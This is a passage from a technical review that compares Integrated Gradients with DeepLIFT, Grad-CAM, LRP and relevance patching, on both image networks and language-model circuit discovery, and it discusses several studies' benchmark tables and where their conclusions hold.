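*Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) also compares maps from many layers, but it uses insertion and deletion instead of grid tests, which measure location. Its main subject is a kind of noise that appears only in hidden layers.

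Many convolutional networks shrink their feature maps with filters that move two positions at a time, so neighbouring positions are multiplied by different weights. Suppose a 2×2 filter has the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1, and the score is the sum of its outputs. In every 2×2 block, the gradient is 1 at three positions and −1 at the fourth. This creates a checkerboard pattern even if the picture is uniform. Because the weights are fixed, taking more steps along IG's path won't average the pattern away.

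Herdt and colleagues tried three remedies. The first trains replacement layers that shrink the map smoothly and imitate the originals. The second averages the gradient over four slightly shifted copies on the backward pass, and the third makes the same change on the forward pass. All three made IG maps smoother. A measure of how much neighbouring values differ fell by an average of 8.6%, 12.2% and 15.7% respectively. The third also reduced ResNet34's accuracy from 73% to 53%.

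They then computed DeepLIFT, IG and the plain gradient at many layers, on the original network and the three altered versions, and reported the best score for each method. Grad-CAM stayed at the last convolutional layer of the original. These are the results for two ordinary ImageNet networks (higher is better for insertion, lower for deletion):

| Network and test | DeepLIFT | IG | Gradient | Grad-CAM |
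|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34, insertion | 0.679 | 0.663 | 0.559 | 0.648 |
| ResNet34, deletion | 0.045 | 0.052 | 0.081 | 0.127 |
| ResNet50, insertion | 0.706 | 0.683 | 0.531 | 0.684 |
| ResNet50, deletion | 0.044 | 0.052 | 0.071 | 0.147 |

The other two networks were a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial examples and a ResNet18 that detects tumours in tissue slides from the Camelyon16 dataset. IG had the best insertion score on both (0.544 and 0.775), and DeepLIFT had the best deletion score on both. Overall, DeepLIFT came first in six of the eight comparisons and IG in two.

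DeepLIFT narrowly beats IG on both networks in the table, by about 0.02 for insertion and less than 0.01 for deletion, on 500 images per network. Each number is the best of many combinations of layer and network version, chosen on the same images used to compute the score, so the table doesn't show which method is better at any given layer. Both methods used a grey baseline, the same colour that replaces removed pixels in the deletion test, so the choice of baseline didn't favour either one. IG scores lower even though it needs many gradients, which is a fair reason to prefer DeepLIFT on these networks.

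For deletion, IG did best at the end of the first of four groups of layers on ResNet34 and ResNet50, and at the pixels on the other two networks. For insertion, its best layers ranged from the pixels to the last convolutional layer. These results don't support a general rule that IG improves in later layers. IG's score rose steadily with depth on GridPG, but that test needs only coarse location, whereas deletion rewards maps sharp enough to pick out the few pixels whose removal changes the network's output fastest.

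Smoother maps weren't always more faithful. Herdt and colleagues compared DeepLIFT at hidden layers of the ImageNet networks before and after the remedies. The trained replacement layers improved the insertion score by 2% but worsened the deletion score by 12%, and the change to the backward pass worsened the deletion score by 16%. They suggest that some positions in the original network count more than their neighbours because the filters move in large steps. If so, part of the checkerboard accurately reflects how the network works, and removing it makes the map smoother but less accurate.

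### Randomising the layers

A faithful map should change when the network changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests this by replacing trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and comparing each new map with the original. According to Herdt and colleagues' summary, some methods gave similar maps for trained and random networks, so those maps depended more on the architecture than on what the network had learned.

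IG is awkward to judge this way because one of its two factors, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, has nothing to do with the weights. With a black baseline, a white digit on a black background keeps its outline whatever the network does, since the background always gets zero. Similar pictures can hide opposite attributions. Take a linear model with two pixels of brightness 0.9 and 0.1:

| Weights | Attributions | Order by absolute value |
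|---|---|---|
| Trained: 2 and −3 | 1.8 and −0.3 | first, second |
| Random: −1 and 2 | −0.9 and 0.2 | first, second |

If the tester draws absolute values, the two maps look alike, with the first pixel bright and the second dim, even though every sign has flipped and the total has changed from 1.5 to −0.7. The similarity is a good reason to distrust visual comparison, but it doesn't establish that IG ignored the weights. Maps that looked different wouldn't establish much either, because a method can respond strongly to the weights and still describe their effect badly.

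Herdt and colleagues randomised ResNet34 from the top down, computed maps at an early layer, and measured how insertion and deletion scores changed, rather than comparing the maps directly. The scores generally got worse as they randomised more layers. For deletion, though, maps from a fully random network still did slightly better than pure noise, so some of the score comes from the architecture alone. They used DeepLIFT, so it remains open whether the same results hold for IG.

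### Linking concepts between layers

In all the tests so far, the attributions explain the network's final output. Attributions can also measure how much a feature in one layer contributes to a feature a few layers later. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) uses these layer-to-layer attributions to draw a graph of how ResNet50 builds its concepts, for instance how "red" contributes to "bird chest" and then to "house finch".

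They build the graph in four steps:

1. At each layer, collect the activation vectors from many images and group them into clusters. The centre of each cluster is a concept.
2. Write each activation vector in a new image as a weighted sum of a few concepts.
3. Run these reconstructed activations through the part of the network between the earlier and the later layer, and measure how closely the result points in the direction of a chosen later concept. The measure is the cosine, weighted by how strongly the later concept is present at each position.
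4. Use an attribution method to divide this score among the weights of the earlier concepts.

The fourth step works with any attribution method, so Kim, Han and Kwak compared five methods on 100 ImageNet images. For each method, they deleted the earlier layer's concepts in order of attribution by setting their weights to zero, and measured how well the later layer still matched its concept. They also tested inserting the concepts one by one. With IG, the match fell most steeply during deletion and rose fastest during insertion, ahead of gradient × input, DeepLIFT, LRP and one other method. They then used IG for the whole graph.

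During insertion, IG's curve sometimes rose above its final value, because the match was better with only the positively attributed concepts than with the complete set. The curve fell again as the concepts with negative attributions were added. This is what should happen if the signs are right, and a test that takes absolute values could not have shown it.

The result is somewhat more credible because the researchers did not invent IG and had developed another attribution method, Sharing Ratio Decomposition (SRD), for explaining whole images. However, the setting suited IG. Its path started with all concept weights at zero, and the test deleted concepts by setting their weights to zero, so the baseline matched the replacement value. The gradients also crossed only the part of the network between one chosen layer and the next, in some cases two or three ResNet50 blocks. This distance was short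 even when the chosen layers were deep in the network.

The use of a cosine should have hurt IG, because a cosine ignores the length of a vector, much as a normalisation layer does, and IG from a zero baseline handles such functions badly. If this part of the network had no bias terms, scaling all the concept weights together would leave the cosine unchanged everywhere except at zero. ResNet50 does have bias terms, so the later layer's activations are not zero even when all the concept weights are, which probably makes the problem less severe. The comparison also depends only on the order of the concepts, so IG can come first even if the sizes of its attributions are wrong.

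In the same study, Kim, Han and Kwak also compared attribution methods on CLIP ViT-L/14, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats them as tokens. They trained sparse autoencoders at each layer and used attributions to find the patches that make a given feature active. They then inserted patches into a blank canvas, highest-ranked first, and measured how quickly the feature became active again. In this test the gradient runs from a hidden feature down to the image, so features in later layers are further from the scored patches, which is the reverse of the concept graph case. IG was still a close second to AttnLRP, a version of LRP with special rules for attention.

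### Whole networks and coarse maps

In this group of studies, IG does worst when it attributes the final output to the input pixels. Kim, Han and Kwak tested 13 existing methods and SRD on 752 images with known object outlines. On a faithfulness measure they call fidelity, where higher is better, IG ranked last on VGG16 with −0.017 and second to last on ResNet50 with −0.016. The plain gradient scored 0.093 on VGG16 and 0.063 on ResNet50, and Grad-CAM scored 0.175 and 0.128.

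But the maps differed in resolution. Grad-CAM's has 7×7 values, which the researchers enlarged to fit the image, while IG's has 224×224. Resolution made a large difference for their own method, SRD, which they ran at three resolutions. On VGG16, it scored 0.206 with a 28×28 map and 0.069 at full resolution, where the best score of any method was 0.107. Much of Grad-CAM's lead over IG may therefore come from the size of its map. Resolution doesn't fully explain IG's deficit, though, since the plain gradient did better at the same resolution.

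*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rankings of attribution methods from convolutional networks carry over to transformers. Its August 2026 benchmark covers 13 methods, 1,000 ImageNet photographs and eight networks, seven of which use some form of attention. It computes IG at the pixels and Grad-CAM near the last layer, as is customary, so it compares layers as well as methods.

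They report the pointing game and a measure of how much a map changes when the image changes slightly:

| Network | Pointing game: IG | Pointing game: Grad-CAM | Sensitivity: IG | Sensitivity: Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 1.11 | 1.94 |
| Swin-B | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.20 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 1.09 | 0.18 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 0.29 |
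| MobileViT | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 1.19 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 1.75 | 1.70 |

A random point lands in the object's box about 61% of the time, because the objects are large and mostly central. On four of the transformers, IG is barely better than that. On ViT-B/16, the plain gradient, gradient × input and a method that follows the attention weights also do little better, all scoring 0.64 or 0.65. On the two EfficientViT networks, which use a simplified form of attention, IG easily beats Grad-CAM. Nishankar and colleagues found that the networks' rankings of the methods had an average rank correlation of only 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

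The pointing game scores only a map's highest pixel, so one stray value among 50,176 can decide the result for IG, whereas Grad-CAM's map is smooth around its highest point. To avoid relying on a single pixel, Nishankar and colleagues also measured what fraction of a map's total lies inside the object's exact outline, for six methods but not for IG. On Swin-B, Grad-CAM scored 1.00 in the pointing game but 0.51 on this measure, against 0.18 for a random map. No method exceeded 0.60 on any network. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM tied at 0.58 with VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of the image.

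The sensitivity results from Nishankar and colleagues also conflict with the stability scores that Kim, Han and Kwak report. Both measures concern small changes to the image, and lower scores are better. On ResNet-50, Nishankar and colleagues find IG more than three times as sensitive as Grad-CAM (0.89 against 0.27), while Kim, Han and Kwak find the reverse (0.17 against 0.76). The two studies use different formulas, so both could be right, but neither alone is enough to conclude that IG is unstable.

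Nishankar and colleagues measure faithfulness by altering random sets of 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the image, and correlating the sets' attributions with the resulting changes in output. They conclude that this measure hardly distinguishes between the 13 methods, so a low value for IG would not be evidence against IG in particular. They used 20 sets per image instead of the usual 100, and say that their conclusion applies only to these settings.

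Another problem with using these scores to judge IG is that they ignore the sign of each attribution. Before scoring, Nishankar and colleagues take the absolute value of every attribution and rescale the map to run from 0 to 1. If one pixel raises the model's output by 1, another lowers it by 1, and IG gets both exactly right, the two pixels end up with the same attribution, even though removing them would change the output in opposite directions. Grad-CAM produces no negative values, so taking absolute values does not affect it.

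## Comparisons inside language models

In language models, researchers mostly use attributions to find circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that carries out one task, such as choosing between "is" and "are". Its nodes can be attention heads, MLP blocks, single neurons or the features of a sparse autoencoder, and its edges carry information from one node to another. To find a circuit, researchers score every node or edge and keep those with the highest scores. They judge an attribution method by how well the resulting circuit works.

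Getting the scores by activation patching, the obvious method, would take a separate run of the network for each node. The models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* have two to four billion parameters and between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. Arora and colleagues count each neuron as a separate node at every position in the text.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects from a single backward pass, but some of its estimates are far off. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, give an example from GPT-2, an early language model. In the indirect object identification task, the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". One attention head has the seventh-largest effect on this task, but attribution patching ranks it 27th because its estimate is less than a quarter of the true effect.

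In 2024, two groups used IG to improve such estimates. Marks and colleagues scored sparse autoencoder features with the variant that moves one unit at a time, while Hanna and colleagues scored edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP), the one-gradient method for edges, multiplies the change in the sending node's output by the slope of the score at the receiving node. Hanna and colleagues' version, EAP-IG, averages that slope over several blends of the original text and a counterfactual one.

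### Scoring a circuit

To test a circuit C, Marks and colleagues replace every node outside it with that node's average activation over a dataset. Let m be the model's preference for the right answer, such as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Faithfulness is then

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(C) is the score with only the circuit intact, m(∅) is the score with every node replaced, and m(M) is the score of the whole model. If these are 3, 0 and 4, faithfulness is 0.75. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1.

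A second score applies the same formula to everything outside the circuit, and it is 0 for a perfect circuit. Papers on circuits call this score "completeness", but it is unrelated to the completeness axiom, so "remainder" is a less confusing name.

### Does averaging gradients help?

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, compares methods for finding circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks. One of its measures averages the distance between faithfulness and 1 over circuits of many sizes, so lower is better. Arora and colleagues reproduce the scores for Llama 3.1:

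| Method for scoring edges | Indirect object | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, one gradient | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Random scores | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

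On this model, averaging gradients did not improve the edge scores overall. The version with blended inputs, which is Hanna and colleagues' method, roughly matched the single gradient. The version with blended activations did much worse on the two ARC sets, which consist of science exam questions. IG did help when the benchmark scored nodes instead of edges: the average improved from 0.45 to 0.41, with gains on four of the five tasks. (All the edge methods in the table did far better than either node method.)

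Zhang and Wang ask a narrower question, namely how close each estimate comes to the measured effect of patching one attention head. Let a be the head's activation, δ the change that patching makes, and M the model's score. A Taylor expansion gives

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term of the Taylor expansion. Zhang and Wang find that most of the error comes from the second-order term, which contains H, the matrix of second derivatives, and that this term comes from the network above the patched unit. That network's curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the unit's own activation function, and the two curvatures were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.04).

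IG can follow this curvature because it takes slopes at several points between a and a + δ. Zhang and Wang ran it for one head at a time, with ten steps, on nine combinations of model and task, and it beat the single gradient on all nine. The table gives five of them. The errors are averages over the five heads with the largest effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The last column is Zhang and Wang's own method, which splits the patch into five steps and adds the second-order term at each:

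| Model and task | One gradient | IG, 10 steps | Second-order, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| GPT-2, Greater-Than | 44.1 | 33.0 | 23.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 40.6 | 40.7 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 17.3 | 18.0 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 63.9 | 64.4 |

Some of these errors are strangely large. When only one head moves, the exact integral equals the patching effect, so IG's error should shrink towards zero as the steps increase. But on the Pythia-410M indirect-object task, it was 17.3% with ten steps and 18.8% with about 40 units of compute. On both fact tasks, IG and the second-order method are within half a point of each other but differ from the measured effect by 40 points or more. Both have probably converged to a different quantity from the one the patching runs measured. If so, IG isn't the source of the remaining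 error. On GPT-2's Greater-Than task, which involves comparing numbers, the two methods instead differ by almost ten points, and more steps might well help IG.

Zhang and Wang judged IG infeasible for models with eight billion parameters or more, at about 25 GPU-days per task. That figure applies when IG is run separately for every head, in which case neither IG nor the second-order correction takes less compute than activation patching.

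### Relevance patching

Instead of averaging many gradients, one can alter a single gradient. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, do this with rules from LRP. Their method, relevance patching (RelP), multiplies the change in a unit's activation by a slope, as attribution patching does:

RelPⱼ = (yⱼ − y′ⱼ) × [slope of the score with respect to yⱼ under the altered rules]

The model runs forward as usual. On the way back, four rules replace the true derivatives:

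- Normalisation: treat the divisor as a constant.
- Activation functions: write SiLU(x) as x × σ(x), where σ is the sigmoid function, and treat σ(x) as a constant. GELU gets the same treatment.
- Attention: treat the attention weights as constants, so that credit flows only through the value vectors.
- Gates: where the model multiplies two activations, halve the gradient.

Linear layers can keep their ordinary gradient, though LRP offers other rules for them too.

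The gate rule prevents double counting in gated MLPs, the kind that Llama models use, where each neuron multiplies two numbers, a and b. The gradient with respect to a is b, so gradient × input assigns ab to a. It also assigns ab to b, so the total is twice the neuron's output. The rule halves both attributions so that they sum to ab. For this one product, IG with a baseline of zero gives exactly the same result.

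Arora and colleagues, who developed RelP independently at about the same time, prove that these rules make the attributions add up across a Llama-style network. In their proof, they multiply each slope by the full activation, which amounts to using a baseline of zero. With a counterfactual text as the baseline, the attributions can add up to the wrong total. For example, if a SiLU unit's input is 1 for the original text and −1 for the counterfactual, its output changes by exactly 1. IG gives 1, RelP gives 2 × σ(1), or about 1.46, and the plain gradient gives about 1.86.

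RelP's attention rule treats the attention weights as constants, so it gives no attribution to a unit that affects the output only by changing those weights. Suppose a head attends to two words with values 1 and 0. The weights are 0.9 and 0.1 for the original text but 0.1 and 0.9 for the counterfactual, so the head's output differs by 0.8. IG applied to the attention scores would attribute all of that difference to them, while RelP would attribute none of it to them.

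Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with attribution patching on eight models, using 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts. The most quoted figures are for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, where the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP's gains were smaller for attention outputs. The MLP result shows that a single ordinary gradient can fail completely where a single altered gradient succeeds. The comparison did not include IG, so it does not show how a path of gradients would have performed.

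They compared RelP with IG on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small six-layer model. The nodes were Marks and colleagues' sparse autoencoder features, and IG used ten steps. The two methods found circuits of about equal faithfulness. RelP was somewhat better when the nodes were neurons, and also for feature circuits without the autoencoders' error terms for attention and MLPs. With either method, about 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while roughly 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. Equal faithfulness is a good result for RelP because it needed one backward pass where IG needed ten.

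### Llama 3.1 on subject–verb agreement

Arora and colleagues repeated this comparison on a much larger model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They built pairs of sentence openings from four templates. A typical pair is "The secretaries near the cars", which calls for "have", and "The secretary near the cars", which calls for "has". For each template, they averaged the attributions over 300 training pairs, took the highest-scoring nodes as the circuit, and tested it on 40 new pairs. They again ran IG with ten steps, interpolating activations rather than inputs.

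Arora and colleagues mainly studied the choice of nodes. Earlier studies had scored the MLP's output vector, whose coordinates have no special meaning. Arora and colleagues scored the activations one stage earlier, where a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. With IG, this change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller at the same quality, a far bigger improvement than any change of attribution method in these studies. The circuits were still somewhat larger than those built from sparse autoencoder features.

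Switching from IG to RelP closed that gap, and about 200 neurons were then enough for near-perfect faithfulness and remainder. RelP also improved faithfulness for MLP outputs and the residual stream. It helped only slightly for autoencoder features of the MLP outputs and not at all for those of the residual stream.

RelP kept its lead when Arora and colleagues used a baseline of zeros for both methods instead of counterfactual texts. It also kept its lead when they replaced the nodes outside the circuit with zeros instead of averages.

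It did less well on MIB, where its average of 0.08 matched that of the single ordinary gradient and was only slightly ahead of EAP-IG with blended inputs. Arora and colleagues call RelP the best method on this benchmark, but it is best on only some of the tasks and ties on two, and they report the best of several RelP variants. The advantage over IG seems clearer for individual neurons than for whole heads and MLP blocks.

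They also scored edges between the top 1,000 neurons, kept the strongest, and compared RelP with EAP-IG's variant. RelP did better, reaching over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges. (The paper gives this as 10% of the candidates, but 1,000 neurons form about 500,000 pairs, so it is 20%.) This version of RelP blocks gradients from passing through the MLPs between two neurons, so that an edge counts only the direct effect of one neuron on the other. A version without the blocks did worse. The paper lists no IG variant with the same blocks, so they may explain some of the lead, rather than RelP's rules.

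Arora and colleagues ran experiments on Gemma 2, with two and nine billion parameters, to check their choice of nodes. They confirmed that MLP activations give much smaller circuits than MLP outputs. They do not say which attribution method did better on these models, so the experiments do not add to the case for RelP over IG.

### Is depth to blame?

All these scores are totals over the whole network, so it is hard to tell in which layers IG performs worse. If sending gradients through many layers is the problem, IG's scores should be less accurate for a neuron in layer 2 of Llama 3.1, which has about 30 layers above it, than for one in layer 30, which has almost none. Arora and colleagues break IG's top-scoring neurons down by layer and find them spread fairly evenly, whereas the top coordinates of the MLP outputs are concentrated in the last two layers. This breakdown shows where IG assigns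 high scores, but not where its scores are inaccurate. A direct test would be to patch a sample of neurons in each layer and compare the effects with both sets of scores.

Two other studies offer partial clues. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* finds that EAP-IG draws more of its circuits from earlier layers than RelP does, but it does not settle which method is right. Zhang and Wang estimated where one-gradient scores are least reliable among the heads in Pythia-410M that have large effects on the indirect-object task. The least reliable scores were concentrated in layers 11 to 15 of 24, whereas a simple build-up of error with network depth would put them in the earliest layers.

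Arora and colleagues write that IG is noisy on deep models and takes a lot of computation to calculate accurately, citing a study by Makino and colleagues. That study is about the number of integration steps, so it supports the claim about computation. It doesn't establish that the errors grow with depth or that the exact integral is noisy.

IG roughly matches RelP in six-layer Pythia-70M and falls behind in 32-layer Llama 3.1, which fits the claim. But the two models also differ in size, training and design (only Llama has gated MLPs, for example), so comparing them can't show which difference explains the gap.

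### Could a better version of IG catch up?

Both comparisons gave IG ten steps, so numerical error is the first explanation to check, most simply by doubling the number of steps a few times and seeing whether the circuits improve. Ten steps may be enough when the path is short and the slopes change slowly, as they apparently did for most of Zhang and Wang's attention heads, but they are far too few when a whole residual stream starts from zero, because of the normalisation layers above it. That could have hurt IG's results in the tests without counterfactual texts, at least for the residual stream. In the tests with pairs, the path normally stays well away from zero.

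The choice of variant looks more promising. Arora and colleagues call conductance arguably the most principled way to apply IG inside a network, but they leave it out of their comparisons. For neurons, they moved the activations. On MIB, moving activations scored 0.16, compared with 0.10 for moving the inputs.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* gives another reason to try blending inputs. It compares EAP-IG, which does this, with RelP on six tasks and five models. Its authors, who invented neither method, measured how much more accuracy on a task fell when they removed that task's circuit than when they removed the circuits of other tasks. For circuits of neurons, the difference was 29.4 percentage points with EAP-IG and 26.8 with RelP. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, RelP did better, with 5.4 points to EAP-IG's 0.7, but neither method found circuits that were very specific to their task.

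IG with blended inputs can therefore perform about as well as RelP at the neuron level. But removing a circuit is a different test from keeping only the circuit, and the models and tasks also differ. Running both IG variants in Arora and colleagues' set-up would show how much of the gap comes from the choice of variant.

A different baseline is less likely to help. In the paired tests, the baseline was the counterfactual text, but the replacement value was a dataset average. RelP had the same mismatch because it multiplies by the same difference in activations. RelP still performed better when the baseline and replacement were both zero.

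### Removing many units at once

Even perfect estimates of single-unit effects can produce a poor circuit. Consider three units with activations of 1 and a baseline of 0, and let the score be

F = min(1, y₁ + y₂) + 0.1 × y₃

The first two units are redundant, so setting either one to zero doesn't change the output. Activation patching therefore gives each of them a score of 0 and y₃ a score of 0.1. A one-unit circuit chosen by these scores would consist of y₃, with a faithfulness of 0.1/1.1, or 9%. Layer IG moves all the units together and gives them scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The one-unit circuit would then be one of the first two units, with a faithfulness of 1/1.1, or 91%.

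The circuit test replaces thousands of units at once, so it favors methods that detect such backups. Taking more steps brings the one-unit version of IG closer to the patching effect, but this may not improve the circuit.

This happens with real models too. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured the exact effect on BERT of removing each word from film reviews. It then ranked the words by these effects or by LRP, removed many of them in order, once from the top and once from the bottom, and measured the gap between the two curves, where a larger gap is better. On IMDB's long reviews, the exact effects scored 3.14. Two versions of LRP scored 6.36 and 6.75, although their correlations with the exact effects were only about 0.25.

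Conversely, Edin and colleagues designed their modified gradients, GIM, to find good circuits, but GIM did significantly worse than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks when Zhang and Wang used it to estimate the effects of single heads. RelP modifies gradients in a similar way, and its high correlations with activation patching on the indirect-object task suggest that it estimates single effects better, but Zhang and Wang did not test it.

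Two good circuits can also contain different parts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the scores that EAP-IG and RelP gave the same components on the same examples had an average rank correlation of 0.36. Of all the heads and MLP blocks that appeared in either method's circuit for a task, only 23% appeared in both. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped more (56%). In the two Gemma 2 models, EAP-IG circuits consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks. The two methods therefore identify quite different parts of a model as the ones that perform a task, even where the methods score about the same.

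### An objection to LRP's rules

You and colleagues also prove that some of the newer LRP rules for transformers break implementation invariance. Their target is AttnLRP, which splits credit equally whenever two numbers are multiplied. Take x₁x₂x₃ at the input (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. A program can multiply the first two numbers first or the last two:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
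| Equal split, (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal split, x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| IG from a zero baseline | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Setting one input to zero | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The order of multiplication doesn't affect the output, but it determines whether x₁ or x₃ gets the largest share of the attribution. IG, by contrast, gives the same attributions for both orders because their gradients are the same.

To see whether this matters in a trained network, You and colleagues built two classifiers of handwritten digits with a simplified form of attention that leaves out softmax. The two shared all their weights and differed only in the order of the matrix multiplications, which a programmer may choose purely for speed. IG gave identical attributions for both classifiers, while AttnLRP's attributions for the two had a correlation of 0.79.

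The objection applies only partly to RelP, because it treats attention weights as constants and so never splits credit between the weights and the values. But its gate rule splits credit equally, so it would give the same conflicting answers as in the table if one product fed directly into another. As with DeepLIFT, this matters less to someone studying how one particular network computes its answer.

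Implementation invariance also didn't make IG accurate. On short film reviews, the correlation between its attributions and the exact effects of removing single words was −0.05, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP. CP-LRP is an older version of LRP that treats attention weights as constants, as RelP does. On the IMDB reviews, the correlations were 0.00 for IG, 0.25 for AttnLRP and 0.26 for CP-LRP. You et al. switched AttnLRP to constant attention weights layer by layer and found the largest gains in the middle and later layers.

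IG's scores of about zero may overstate its failure. You and colleagues removed a word by hiding it from the attention mechanism, a change that no baseline for the word's embedding reproduces exactly. They also scaled every map to sum to 1, which flips all the signs in a map whose total is negative. Still, they applied IG to the whole of BERT, from the output down to the word embeddings, and in that setting both versions of LRP, which need only one backward pass, better predicted the effect of removing a word.
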